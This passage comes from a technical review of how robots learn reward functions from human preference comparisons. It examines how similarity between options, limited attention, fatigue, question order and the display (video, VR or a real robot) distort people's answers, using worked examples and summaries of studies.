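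In LESS, the problem can arise only when people choose the best of three or more motions. With two motions, each resembles the other equally, so both scores shrink by the same factor and the probabilities match those of the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose the robot shows motions A, B and C from the coffee example together with a near-copy of A. If people split A's 57% evenly between A and the near-copy, each gets 29% and C keeps its 35%. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model will conclude that C is better than A by 0.19, although A is better by 0.5. Repeating the query will make the robot more certain of this wrong conclusion.

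Similarity matters more for demonstrations, which a robot interprets as choices from all the motions the person could have shown. Since it cannot list them all, it compares the demonstration with a random sample. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. Given a single demonstration of that task and samples of up to 100 alternatives, LESS reached conclusions that varied less from sample to sample than the Boltzmann-rational model's did. When the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann-rational model was more consistent. The researchers did not know the participants' true rewards, so they could not tell which model was more accurate.

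### Differences that people overlook

Even when comparing only two motions, a person may miss something that matters to them. If the cautious person from the coffee example considers only time, motion A seems worth −4 and motion B −2, so they will pick B 88% of the time. If they also noticed the tilt, they would pick A 88% of the time. A robot that uses the ordinary Boltzmann formula will learn from the first set of choices that this person is in a hurry. The FARPLS paper, which describes a system for labelling pairs of robot videos, reports that labellers do overlook features, and some researchers now give each feature its own β to allow for this.

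Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out what limited attention does to learning from comparisons in general. The theory draws on the economics of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of taking it in. For each query,

log odds of choosing A over B = attention × (R_A − R_B) + default.

The default is a bias towards one option, caused for example by its position on the screen. The Boltzmann-rational model is the special case in which the default is zero and attention equals β for every query.

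In this theory, people can split almost evenly between two motions either because the motions have nearly equal rewards or because the difference is hard to see. If attention is 0.1 for the query between A and B, the cautious person will choose A 55% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 will then infer a reward difference of 0.2, although the real difference is 2.

If attention is equally low for every query, the robot still learns the right order, but slowly. Suppose it knows that one of two motions is better by 2 and only has to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing derives a lower limit on the number of answers it needs, assuming no default. With attention at 0.1, the limit is just over 80 answers. Halving the attention raises it to more than 320.

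Uneven attention can make the robot learn the wrong ranking of options. Xing gives an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. For a robot, Y and Z might be the same motion except that Z visibly tips the cup, while X is hard to compare with either because it follows a different path.

| Query | Reward difference | Attention | Share choosing the better motion |
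|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X or Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Y or Z | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right on every query. Suppose the robot asks each query 100 times. X wins 60 times against Y and 60 times against Z, or 120 times in total. Y wins 40 times against X and 88 times against Z, or 128 times in total. When a robot asks about every pair equally often, the rewards that best fit the Boltzmann-rational model always rank the options by their total wins. Here the fitted rewards are 1.11 for Y, 0.98 for X and 0 for Z, so the robot wrongly concludes that Y is the best motion. It also predicts that people choose Y over X 53% of the time, although they choose X 60% of the time.

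These answers violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no Boltzmann-rational person could give them. The odds of choosing X over Z are only 1.5 to 1, but the answers to the other two queries imply 11 to 1.

More answers will not correct the ranking, because the shares will settle closer to 60%, 60% and 88%, and the rewards that best fit those shares put Y first. But a different mix of queries can change the ranking. If the robot asks about X and Y three times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted reward for X is 0.18 higher than the one for Y. The people and their answers are the same, so the reward the robot learns depends partly on which questions it asks.

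A more flexible model would not solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that answers alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. The 60% for X over Z fits both a reward difference of 2 with attention of 0.2 and a difference of 0.4 with attention of 1. Any rewards the robot proposes will fit the answers perfectly under some set of defaults. To tell these explanations apart, the robot needs further assumptions or other measurements, such as where people look or how long they take to answer.

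All of these results are mathematical and follow only if people answer by the formula, which nobody has yet tested on robot motions. For human preferences, Xing uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two language models gave the better reply. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, circular patterns that no single set of rewards can produce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

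The votes therefore conflict with the Boltzmann-rational model, but they don't show that attention is the reason. They come from many voters and many kinds of question, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can be enough to create circular patterns.

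## Do answers change with fatigue and with the order of the questions?

A robot that uses one β for a whole session assumes that a person's hundredth answer is as reliable as their first, and that neither answer depends on the motions they saw earlier. To study the effects of long sessions, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first had twelve people each compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table into a bin, which took 15 minutes on average. They then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their choices. Three described boredom and mental exhaustion, and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

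Other problems started with the first few pairs, before anyone could be tired, because people settled on criteria before they knew what the robot could do. One participant thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, since it would probably fail to grasp a fallen can. After seeing the robot knock a can down and pick it up anyway, the participant gave collisions a lower priority. Others didn't know how long the paths usually were, so they couldn't tell whether a path was long. Early answers can therefore be worse than later ones, whereas fatigue would make the later answers worse.

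Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system, also called FARPLS, and compared it with plain side-by-side videos. They gave each system to 21 people, who judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. FARPLS marked key moments such as collisions and charted the features that made a motion unusual. It showed varied pairs first so that people could learn the range of motions. After each repeat, it praised people if their answer matched their earlier one and suggested a break if it didn't.

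Retest agreement averaged 79% with the plain videos and 89% with FARPLS, a statistically significant difference. If all the pairs were equally hard and people always chose one of the two motions, these figures would mean that people chose the better motion 88% and 94% of the time. FARPLS users also spent 39% longer on the task and found it less boring.

Fatigue is only one possible reason for the lower agreement with plain videos. Another is that people missed information. Of the 21 people in that group, 14 had overlooked contact force and 8 how the robot held the can relative to its gripper. The messages about repeats may also have prompted FARPLS users to remember their answers.

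If label quality fell during the session, people would match their original answers less often on late repeats than on early ones, but Lyu and colleagues scored each person on all ten repeats together. The plain-video group's 210 repeats would be enough to detect a fall in agreement of about 11 percentage points between the first half and the second. Such a fall could also occur because people had more time to forget their original answers before the later repeats. The system drew each repeat at random from the pairs a person had already judged, so the original answer was about 8 pairs back at the first repeat and 53 pairs back at the last.

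Self-reports are a poor substitute for this measurement. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in their answers, although one was clearly more consistent. People also spent less time on each pair as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity, but people would also speed up if they were tired and wanted to finish.

### Tired people or harder questions?

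When someone answered a repeated question differently, FARPLS asked whether they were tired. But people who aren't tired also reverse many of their answers when they like two options almost equally, and these close comparisons tend to come late in a session. FARPLS deliberately moves from pairs of varied options to pairs of similar ones, and algorithms that search for a person's favourite do so as a side effect.

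The error rate rises from 12% to 38% if the reward difference shrinks from 2 to 0.5 while β stays at 1. It rises by the same amount if the difference stays at 2 and tiredness lowers β from 1 to 0.25, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference. A rising error rate is therefore evidence of fatigue only if the researcher knows that the queries stayed equally hard.

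*DAPPER* (2025), which proposes a way to generate queries that people can tell apart more easily, also tests how similarity between the options affects answers. The researchers told participants which feature value to aim for, so each query had a correct answer. When the options were very similar, people called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the options differed enough. Similarity alone can therefore change answers a lot, though much of the change appears as "can't tell" when people have that choice.

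Repeating early queries late in the session would separate fatigue from difficulty. Suppose a researcher picks queries with a reward difference of 2 and asks each one twice near the start and twice near the end. The table shows the retest agreement that the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, assuming people don't remember their earlier answers.

| What changed during the session | Both answers early | Both answers late | One early, one late |
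|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other queries, which became harder | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| β fell from 1 to 0.25 | 79% | 53% | 59% |
| The person's preference reversed | 79% | 79% | 21% |

About 40 repeats of each kind would be enough to tell 79% from 59%. Most robot experiments, including those in *CRED* and by Merker and colleagues, are too short for this, often because the researchers limit the number of queries to avoid tiring participants. These limits are reasonable, but they prevent the experiments from measuring fatigue.

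In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to compare videos of a robot fetching items in a kitchen. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, so the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants had completed about 41 comparisons, at roughly 44 seconds each. They reported a much higher workload than when they described their preferences in their own words, which took about six minutes.

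Shankar and colleagues measured how hard the work felt, not whether the answers got worse. One participant's fatigue carried over into the next part of the experiment. This person went straight from the comparisons to the spoken or written feedback and rated the feedback as so much effort that its group average rose above that of a simple questionnaire. Without this person, the average effort rating was lower for the feedback than for the questionnaire.

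### When the preference itself changes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three reasons why answers may depend on when a question is asked: people learn how the task works, their preferences change, or their effort varies. Reduced effort would lower β. A changed preference requires new reward weights, and lowering β instead would make the robot give too little weight to clear answers.

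Physical fatigue can change people's preferences. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) tested six people with a motorised elbow brace that helped them lift weights. They first did 0, 15 or 30 curls without assistance, which the researchers treated as different levels of fatigue. In each condition they then tried 26 brace settings, rated each one as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compared it with the one before. After 30 curls, people on average preferred stronger help that began earlier in the lift, with both the light and the heavy weight.

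One would expect this of a tired arm, but the researchers always tested the lowest dose first and the highest last, to keep leftover fatigue out of the fresh conditions. Participants therefore had more practice by the time they reached the higher doses, and practice could explain part of the change, as it did for the newcomers in Ingraham's ankle experiment. The dose is also the number of curls prescribed, not a measure of how tired anyone was.

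The experiment cannot show whether fatigue made the answers noisier. If a participant preferred a setting they had rated lower, Baek and colleagues had them repeat the latest rating and comparison until the two agreed, and kept only the final answers. This removed contradictions that could have revealed a falling β.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether a robot should take weight and fatigue into account when it learns. They gave each learner only five settings per condition and compared its estimate with one based on all of a person's answers in that condition. The correlation was 0.48 for a learner that treated every condition separately, 0.53 for one that shared information between similar conditions, and 0.39 for one that ignored conditions. However, the learner that ignored conditions was slightly better at predicting answers it had not seen. The correlations may exaggerate how much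 ignoring conditions hurts the estimates, because the researchers fitted the benchmark separately to each condition. The study had six participants, and it is still unclear whether a robot should track fatigue.

People's criteria can also appear to change as a robot improves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare videos of a robot folding shorts on several named criteria, then retrained the robot and collected new comparisons. The early labels were mainly about whether each of the three folds happened. Once the robot folded reliably, the labels shifted towards wrinkles and the alignment of the finished shorts.

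A person whose weights never changed could still produce the shift that Torne and colleagues describe as more perfectionist feedback later on. If a missed fold lowers the reward by 10 and a wrinkle by 1, missed folds dominate the comparison while the robot still makes them. Once both videos show every fold, only wrinkles can make a difference. The researchers also dropped the label for any criterion on which someone judged two videos equal, which would remove many labels about folds once the robot had mastered them. They had defined the criteria for this task in advance, so the shift does not show people thinking of new ones.

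A change in how much the same wrinkle matters would be evidence of a changed preference. With the weights above and β = 1, people should choose the shorts with one fewer wrinkle 73% of the time in every round. If they did so 95% of the time in the last round, either the weight on wrinkles would have roughly tripled or β would have risen. Showing some of the first round's videos again in the last round would help distinguish the two, since a higher β would also make answers about folds more consistent.

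The evidence that experience changes preferences between whole robots is more direct. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants repeatedly chose which of several robots they would rather work with. Each robot adapted to them in a different way, and their choices shifted significantly over the trials.

### How an earlier motion can affect an answer

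The simplest order effect is a constant bias towards whichever motion comes first, like the default in Xing's model. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the first motion. At β = 1, the cautious person from the coffee example then chooses A over B 92% of the time when A comes first and 82% when it comes second. For A and C, whose rewards differ by only 0.5, the figures are 73% and 50%. A bias that makes little difference to an easy query can therefore hide a real preference in a near-tie, so order effects matter more when an algorithm asks about many near-ties.

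If the robot shows A and then B, memory could cause such a lean. In the hip exoskeleton experiment by Ramella and colleagues, people had just felt the second pattern of assistance but had to recall the first. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) notes that people scoring a series of items are more likely to remember the first and last ones. A fresh memory of the second pattern counts in its favour if it was comfortable and against it if it was not, so a designer can't tell from this alone which pattern will benefit.

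Some systems instead ask people to compare each new motion with the one before, as Tucker's and Baek's exoskeleton experiments did. The earlier motion can then act as an anchor, a reference point from which people judge the next. A terrible handover makes the next one look better than it is if people focus on the differences (a contrast effect), and worse if they focus on the similarities. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites a 1972 finding that the two preceding candidates accounted for up to 12% of the variation in ratings of the next.

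If a terrible handover comes just before handover A, a contrast effect can make A seem better than it is. This shouldn't change the answer when people compare those two, because A ought to win anyway. But if A still seems better than it is when C follows, people will choose A over C too often. Baek's elbow experiment guards against a simpler bias, a constant lean towards the newer setting, by ending each sequence with the setting that began it. Every setting is then the newer one in one comparison and the older one in another, so the bias helps it once and hurts it once.

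An anchor can last much longer if the person's favourite stays on the screen, as it can in the favourite box of an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. Suppose the cautious person's favourite so far is A, and a new motion D is four seconds faster but tips the cup three degrees further. D's reward is higher by 0.8, so the person should choose it 69% of the time. If they also mark a motion down by 0.2 for each second and each degree of difference from A, they mark D down by 1.4 and choose it only 35% of the time. The robot will learn too little about the value of speed, and the same anchor will also distort the next comparison.

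Anchoring can also make people look more reliable. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an anchor before rating chatbots gave scores closer to it and were generally more consistent than people who did not. High retest agreement may therefore come from a shared reference point rather than a settled preference.

In an experiment described in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, people rated the comfort of an ankle exoskeleton inconsistently even though the rating line showed their previous rating. They rated the same settings in two rounds. The rounds agreed on whether a setting rated higher than, lower than or level with the previous one in only 48% of cases for one question and 46% for the other, when chance would give about a third. When people reported a difference in both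 rounds, its direction matched 60% of the time. In the Boltzmann-rational model, that corresponds to choosing the better setting 72% of the time.

### What the experiments on order found

*The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about robot motions. Ten people walked for two minutes with each of three gait patterns while a treadmill exoskeleton moved their legs. One pattern was predicted from the wearer's body, one was an average, and one came from a randomly chosen person. The researchers varied the order, and the wearers did not know how the patterns differed.

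People rated whichever pattern came third about 1.4 points more comfortable and more natural than the first on seven-point scales. Their final rankings for comfort and naturalness also favoured the third over the first. The choice of pattern made no significant difference to these rankings, although people rated their confidence in the rankings at about 8 out of 10. Order did not significantly affect which pattern people liked best overall, but a p-value of 0.06 with ten participants does not rule out an effect.

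Luciani and colleagues think people were getting used to the exoskeleton, but a better memory of the last pattern would produce the same result. Repeating the first pattern at the end would help to separate these explanations. Either effect would mislead a robot that always starts with gentle assistance and makes it stronger, because growing comfort would look like a preference for strong assistance.

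An experiment with two robot faces suggests the opposite. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people give positive or negative feedback on recordings of a robot picking up and placing a soft toy. Each person saw the robot once with a cute face and once with a plain one. Their overall ratings of the robot averaged 3.86 out of 5 the first time they saw it and 3.35 the second time. This gap is little more than one standard error if the two sets of ratings are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

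The cuteness ratings may show a contrast effect. The cute face scored higher when it came second (4.29) than when it came first (3.71), while the plain face scored lower when it came second (2.43) than when it came first (3.14). Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. But the seven people who saw the plain face first rated both faces higher than the other seven did, so they may just have been more generous.

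*When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found no clear order effect in a larger group. In a mock hospital, 32 people prepared a patient's tray twice, once with a robot that followed them and kept offering help and once with a robot that intervened only occasionally. Thirteen people preferred the robot they met first, 16 preferred the second, and 3 had no preference. With so few answers, the true share preferring the first robot could be from about 26% to 63%, so a sizeable order effect in either direction is still possible. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) likewise found that the differences in people's questionnaire answers between conditions did not depend on the order of the conditions.

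Apart from the gait experiment, these results concern whole robots that people watched or worked with for several minutes, and even the gait experiment used ratings and a final ranking of three patterns. No published experiment appears to have shown people the same two robot trajectories in both orders and compared their choices. Designers already guard against order effects when the judge is an AI model. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), in which a model compares pairs of robot videos, combines judgments from both orders and instructs the model to analyse the second video first.

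The same experiment with people would need fairly few answers if it used near-ties. To detect the lean of 0.5 described above, a researcher would need about 80 answers in each order for motions A and B, but only about 35 for A and C.

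## Do people answer differently to a video, a simulation and a real robot?

Preference queries often show a robot's motions as videos or in a simulation, because playing two motions on a real robot is slow and sometimes unsafe. The Boltzmann-rational model has no term for the display, so it predicts the same answers for a video, a simulation and a real robot. If people's answers do depend on the display, a robot may learn motions that look good on a screen but that people would not choose in person.

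### The same queries on three displays

The most direct test with trajectories is the navigation experiment in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*. In each query, a small simulated robot drove two routes from the same start to the same goal, past boxes and a motionless person. The routes came from different policies, rules that set the robot's next move from what it senses. The researchers trained four policies to behave differently from one another and discarded routes that hit something or crossed themselves.

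In virtual reality, participants wore a headset and saw the robot from the motionless person's position. First-person video, shown on a monitor, gave the view from the same position through a camera that turned to follow the robot. Top-down video showed the whole scene from above, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place. None of the three displays involved a physical robot. On each, participants watched two routes one after the other, without replays, and had to choose one. The 31 participants each answered the same 25 queries on all three displays, in random order, for a total of 2,325 answers.

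People chose the same route in virtual reality and top-down video 69.2% of the time, in virtual reality and first-person video 68.6% of the time, and in the two kinds of video 67.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that preferences change with the display and advise designers to use one display when collecting or merging answers.

However, nobody answered a query twice on the same display, so these figures have no baseline. By the retest formula, a person with one fixed preference who picks their favourite 81% of the time (a reward difference of about 1.45 at β = 1) will agree with themselves 69% of the time, whatever the display. A person who always picks their favourite, but whose favourite depends on the display in 31% of queries, would also agree with themselves 69% of the time across displays.

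In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who compared plain videos of a robot arm gave the same answer 79% of the time when a query was repeated on the same display. If the navigation queries were equally hard, the change of display would account for a drop of about 10 points. But Lyu's participants saw both motions side by side, whereas the navigation participants had to remember the first route while they watched the second, which alone could lower agreement. Repeating about 75 navigation queries on one display, or two to three per person, would have supplied the missing baseline and been enough to tell 79% from 69%.

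The three agreement figures also imply how often each display was the odd one out, because when a person's three answers to a query are not all the same, exactly one differs from the other two. People gave the same answer on all three displays for 52% of the queries. First-person video was the odd one out for 16.8%, top-down video for 16.2% and virtual reality for 14.6%.

Virtual reality was the odd one out least often, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. If people had shown preferences in the headset that they didn't show with either kind of video, it should have been the odd one out most often. This counts against a large difference between answers given in a headset and on a screen, but doesn't rule out a small one.

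The researchers also note that agreement varied considerably between participants. The standard deviation was 9.6 percentage points for virtual reality and top-down video, 11.8 for virtual reality and first-person video, and 14.2 for the two kinds of video. With only 25 queries each, people who all had the same underlying agreement rate would still show a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the 9.6 is roughly what chance alone would produce.

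The other two are larger than chance predicts, and a spread of 14.2 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Both involve first-person video, so perhaps people differ in how well they can judge a route from that view. Participants' impressions fit this explanation. They reported a significantly clearer understanding of the space in virtual reality than in first-person video, and nobody ranked first-person video as the display they would most like to use.

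### Which way the answers moved

When people chose one route in virtual reality and the other on video, the one they chose on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and it sometimes passed closer to the person. This pattern is better evidence that the display matters than the changes alone, because ordinary inconsistency should make people switch towards such routes as often as away from them.

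The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, because they had not controlled how the two routes in each query differed. They compared three pairs of displays on six measures, and one or two of those 18 comparisons may look notable by chance. People gave different answers in virtual reality and top-down video about 240 times. A simple check would be to count how many of those times the route chosen in virtual reality gave the person more room. If the display had no effect, the share would be about half, and 57% or more would be reasonable evidence of an effect.

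Such a count still would not show why people switched. A straight route past someone is often shorter and brings the robot closer to them, so people who chose it on video may have cared more about taking a direct route, cared less about keeping a distance, or misjudged how close the robot came.

To see whether the display affects what a robot learns, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the answers from each display. They used each model to train a policy, giving the learned reward a weight of 20% and the original navigation reward 80%. The original reward favours reaching the goal quickly without collisions. They trained a fourth policy without preferences. The table gives averages over 1,000 random scenes.

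| Source of preferences | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Area under the path (smaller is straighter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 2.2 m² |
| Top-down video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 1.8 m² |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 3.4 m² |
| None | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 2.1 m² |

Two of the policies behaved in line with people's answers. The one trained on answers from virtual reality kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the one trained on answers from top-down video, which drove the straightest routes. People had favoured shorter, straighter routes in first-person video than in virtual reality, yet the policy trained on their first-person video answers drove the longest and least direct routes of all.

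A possible reason is that reinforcement learning can produce different policies from the same data when only the random starting point changes. Averaging over 1,000 scenes gives a precise result for each policy, but the researchers report only one policy per display. Training several policies on each set of answers would show whether 13 centimetres is more than the usual variation between runs.

### How close people let a robot come

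Even if the difference in clearance is real, virtual reality may not give the right answer. Only a comparison with a physical robot can show which display predicts what people want in person. Participants felt more confident in their judgments in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and 81% ranked it the most useful display for judging the robot. But Lyu and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to consistency.

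*Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (Li, van Almkerk and colleagues, 2019) found that people preferred to be closer to a real robot than to a virtual one. According to Li's 2018 thesis of the same title, the real robot was a Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, and the virtual one was a copy of it. People also found the virtual robot more discomforting, which may explain why they kept further away. A navigation policy trained on answers from virtual reality could therefore give people more room than they want.

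Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, found a gap in the same direction, but it didn't last. A wheeled robot guided 30 people around an art gallery, each either in reality, in virtual reality or in a game on a monitor. On the way to the first painting, people followed the real robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres, the one in virtual reality at 0.98 metres and the one on the monitor at 1.98 metres. At the fifth and last painting, the average distance differed from that in reality by only 1 centimetre in virtual reality and 12 centimetres on the monitor.

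Skill with the controls probably explains much of the early gap on the monitor, where people steered with a gamepad. The six who had never used one followed at 2.24 metres on average, compared with 1.58 metres for the four who had. A robot that treated following distance as a preference would have partly learned how well each person could steer.

To find out how much the gap varies from person to person, researchers have to test the same people with both robots. Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) did so in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, with about two dozen students who sat in a chair while a small robot approached from different directions. The students marked the most comfortable distance by saying "stop" to the physical robot and by pressing a button for the virtual one, which a tablet overlaid on its camera view of the room.

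Students' average distances from the physical and virtual robots differed by anywhere from zero to almost a metre. The physical robot's stopping delay may explain part of the difference. It moved at 33 centimetres per second and took about a second to stop, so it ended up about 33 centimetres closer than students intended unless they allowed for the delay. The virtual robot stopped almost at once.

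The gaps differed greatly between people, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's answers would not correct them. Nigro and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the distance for the physical robot from the distance for the virtual one. It reduced the error by 58% to 88% for the students they tested it on, who had some of the largest gaps.

None of these participants chose between trajectories, but preferred distances affect such choices. Given a route that passes at 0.75 metres and one that passes at 1 metre, a person who likes to be 0.74 metres from the real robot and 0.98 metres from its virtual copy would probably choose the closer route for the real robot and the farther one for the virtual copy.

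### Choices made live and on video

Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, came closer to a preference query by asking people to choose between directions of approach. A robot brought a television remote control to each of 15 people, seated in an armchair, from the front, the left and the right. The same people also watched videos of the robot doing this for an actor, filmed partly from the actor's point of view. About half saw the live robot first. After each version, the participants said which direction they liked most and least, and judged the robot's speed.

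The table's last column shows how often a person's two answers would match by chance, given how often people chose each answer overall.

| Judgment | Same answer live and on video | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most preferred direction | 58% | 44% |
| Least preferred direction | 85% | 74% |
| Speed (too slow, about right or too fast) | 87% | 47% |

Most of the 85% agreement comes from a widespread dislike of the frontal approach. In each version, 11 of the 13 people whose answers Woods and colleagues compared liked it least, so a person's two answers would usually match even if they were unrelated. For the most preferred direction, agreement was only slightly above chance. Speed was the only judgment where a person's answer to the video was a good predictor of their answer to the live robot.

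Six people changed their preferred direction between the live robot and the video, but this does not show that video altered anyone's preference. Four of the six switched between left and right, and Woods and colleagues think these people had no strong preference between the two sides. If so, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that they would often have switched even after seeing the live robot both times. Each person saw every direction twice in each version, as a consistency check, but the researchers do not report how consistent people were.

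Woods and colleagues found no significant shift between live and video, but 15 people are too few to detect a moderate one. Their test detects changes that go mainly in one direction. With six changes, a simple test of this kind would reach significance only if all six went the same way.

Agreement about the robot's stopping distance was 66% for the frontal approach, 60% for the left and 80% for the right. Some people may have judged the distance differently because the live robot actually stopped at a different distance, so these figures could understate how well video conveys distance. The live robot's stopping point varied by up to 15 centimetres either side of the intended half metre, and it stopped at people's feet if they had stretched out their legs.

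In *A Study of Preference and Comfort for Users Immersed in a Telepresence Robot* (Widagdo, Suomalainen and colleagues, 2022), a larger group, of 32 people, made a forced choice between two versions of the same drive. Through a headset, they watched a recording from a camera on a real robot that drove 61 metres through a university building. In one version the view turned with the robot, and in the other it kept facing the same way unless the viewer turned.

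Of the 32 people, 23 chose the steady view, a significant majority, as in an earlier version of the experiment with a simulated robot. When asked which version was more comfortable, 21 chose the steady view. That is not significantly more than half, whereas the simulation had produced a significant majority on this question too. This difference is weak evidence that the real robot changed people's answers, because 21 and 23 are so close and because different people took part in the simulation.

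Widagdo and colleagues also found that participants considered the real robot's speed and distance from walls and people about right, as they had in the simulation. This supports the finding that people can judge speed on a display. But the robot never exceeded 0.7 metres per second and never came within 0.95 metres of a wall or 1.2 metres of a person, so the experiment did not test the close passes where a display is most likely to affect people's answers.

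### Why ratings are weaker evidence

In most comparisons of real and simulated robots, people rate the robot, which is only indirect evidence of how they would choose between its motions. If a change of display raises the ratings of two motions by a point each, the difference between them stays the same, so the choice should too. If it raises one rating by a point and lowers the other by a point, the average stays the same but the choice may change.

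Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, compared four groups of 40 people. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another steered a character through a simulation of the same room. The other two groups watched videos recorded from the first two groups' points of view. Each session had two tasks. In the first, a person followed the robot around obstacles, and in the second, the robot led them to artworks to help find out which were fakes.

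In the first task, people rated the real robot slightly more competent than the simulated one, at 4.85 against 4.55 out of 7. In the second task, the setting made no significant difference, but people who took part rated the robot more competent than those who watched, at 5.56 against 5.20. Tsoi and colleagues describe both effects as very small. They found that neither setting nor participation significantly affected how much discomfort people associated with the robot.

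A simple correction for video would not work even for the competence ratings. In the first task, people who watched videos of the real robot rated its competence higher than those who followed it themselves (5.05 against 4.65), the reverse of the result in the second task. Recruitment may also have affected the ratings, since only the people who met the real robot came to the laboratory and everyone else took part online.

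The clearest differences in this experiment were in workload. People reported more mental demand in the simulated setting than in the real one (3.15 against 2.45 out of 7), more effort (3.18 against 2.51) and more frustration (2.21 against 1.68). These figures include people who watched videos of each setting. If a tiring display makes people choose less carefully, it would lower β over a long session. Nobody in this experiment answered preference queries, so it did not test whether this happens.

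How realistic a picture looks can affect ratings even when the robots do the same thing. In the first experiment in *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, by Canning, Donahue and Scheutz, 24 people directed two robots at once through the robots' own cameras. The researchers did not tell them that one robot was real and the other was a simulation in a copy of the same room. People performed equally well with both, yet on nine-point scales they rated the real robot as more collaborative (4.76 against 3.53) and more useful (4.51 against 3.38). This may be partly because the real robot's picture was always at the top of the screen and people always rated that robot first.

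By contrast, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, found that the display had little effect. They analysed ratings from 119 people who watched a humanoid robot talk with an actor live, through a headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary one. The live scene felt more immediate than either screen, but ratings of how eerie or likable the robot was, and of whether people would buy one, did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 30 people per group, the study could detect only medium or large effects. The robot also sat on a stool throughout, so the result may not apply to one that moves around people.

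People can also give similar ratings in real and virtual settings but behave differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people worked with patrolling robots to protect computer servers from hackers and overheating, either in real university buildings or in an on-screen copy. Trust and performance did not differ significantly between the two settings, but most people in the real buildings stayed in a central monitoring room, while those in the virtual ones patrolled.

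The effort of walking may explain part of this. People reported much more physical demand in the real buildings and more mental demand in the virtual ones. A preference query about whether the robot or the person should walk to the far building could therefore get different answers in the two settings, although people trusted the robots equally in both.

### When the robot touches the person

Physical contact is hard to show on video. In *A Video-Based Crowdsourcing Study on User Perceptions of Physically Assistive Robots* (Li and Seifi, 2025), a robot arm wiped people's forearms with a damp sponge, pulled a blanket off their legs and pulled a sleeve up their arms. After each task, the 16 participants watched eight videos of it and rated how closely each resembled what they had just experienced. The videos showed a first-person view, a long shot, a close-up or all three together, each with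 and without the robot's sound.

The average ratings were between 7 and 9 on a nine-point scale. Videos with sound scored higher than silent ones, but neither sound nor camera angle had a statistically significant effect. Of the 16 participants, 12 said they preferred the videos with sound and 8 said they preferred the first-person view. The sleeve videos seemed less like the real experience than the sponge videos, with averages of 7.40 and 7.94.

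These high ratings do not show that a video can replace the experience. Participants had just felt the sponge, so they could fill in its pressure from memory, which someone who has only seen the video cannot do. They also felt only one speed and one distance for each task, and a video could closely resemble that motion but still fail to show how it differs from a faster one.

Li and Seifi then showed the first-person videos with sound to 110 people online, varying the arm's speed and a distance. People associated more discomfort with wiping with the sponge at 3 centimetres per second than at 30 (2.96 against 2.53), although they also found the slower robot warmer and more competent. Earlier research on touch had found 3 centimetres per second the most pleasant speed for stroking. People who feel the slow wiping may dislike it too, or the viewers may have missed what makes it pleasant. Researchers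 would need to ask people who have felt both speeds to find out.

### Hidden features and lower β

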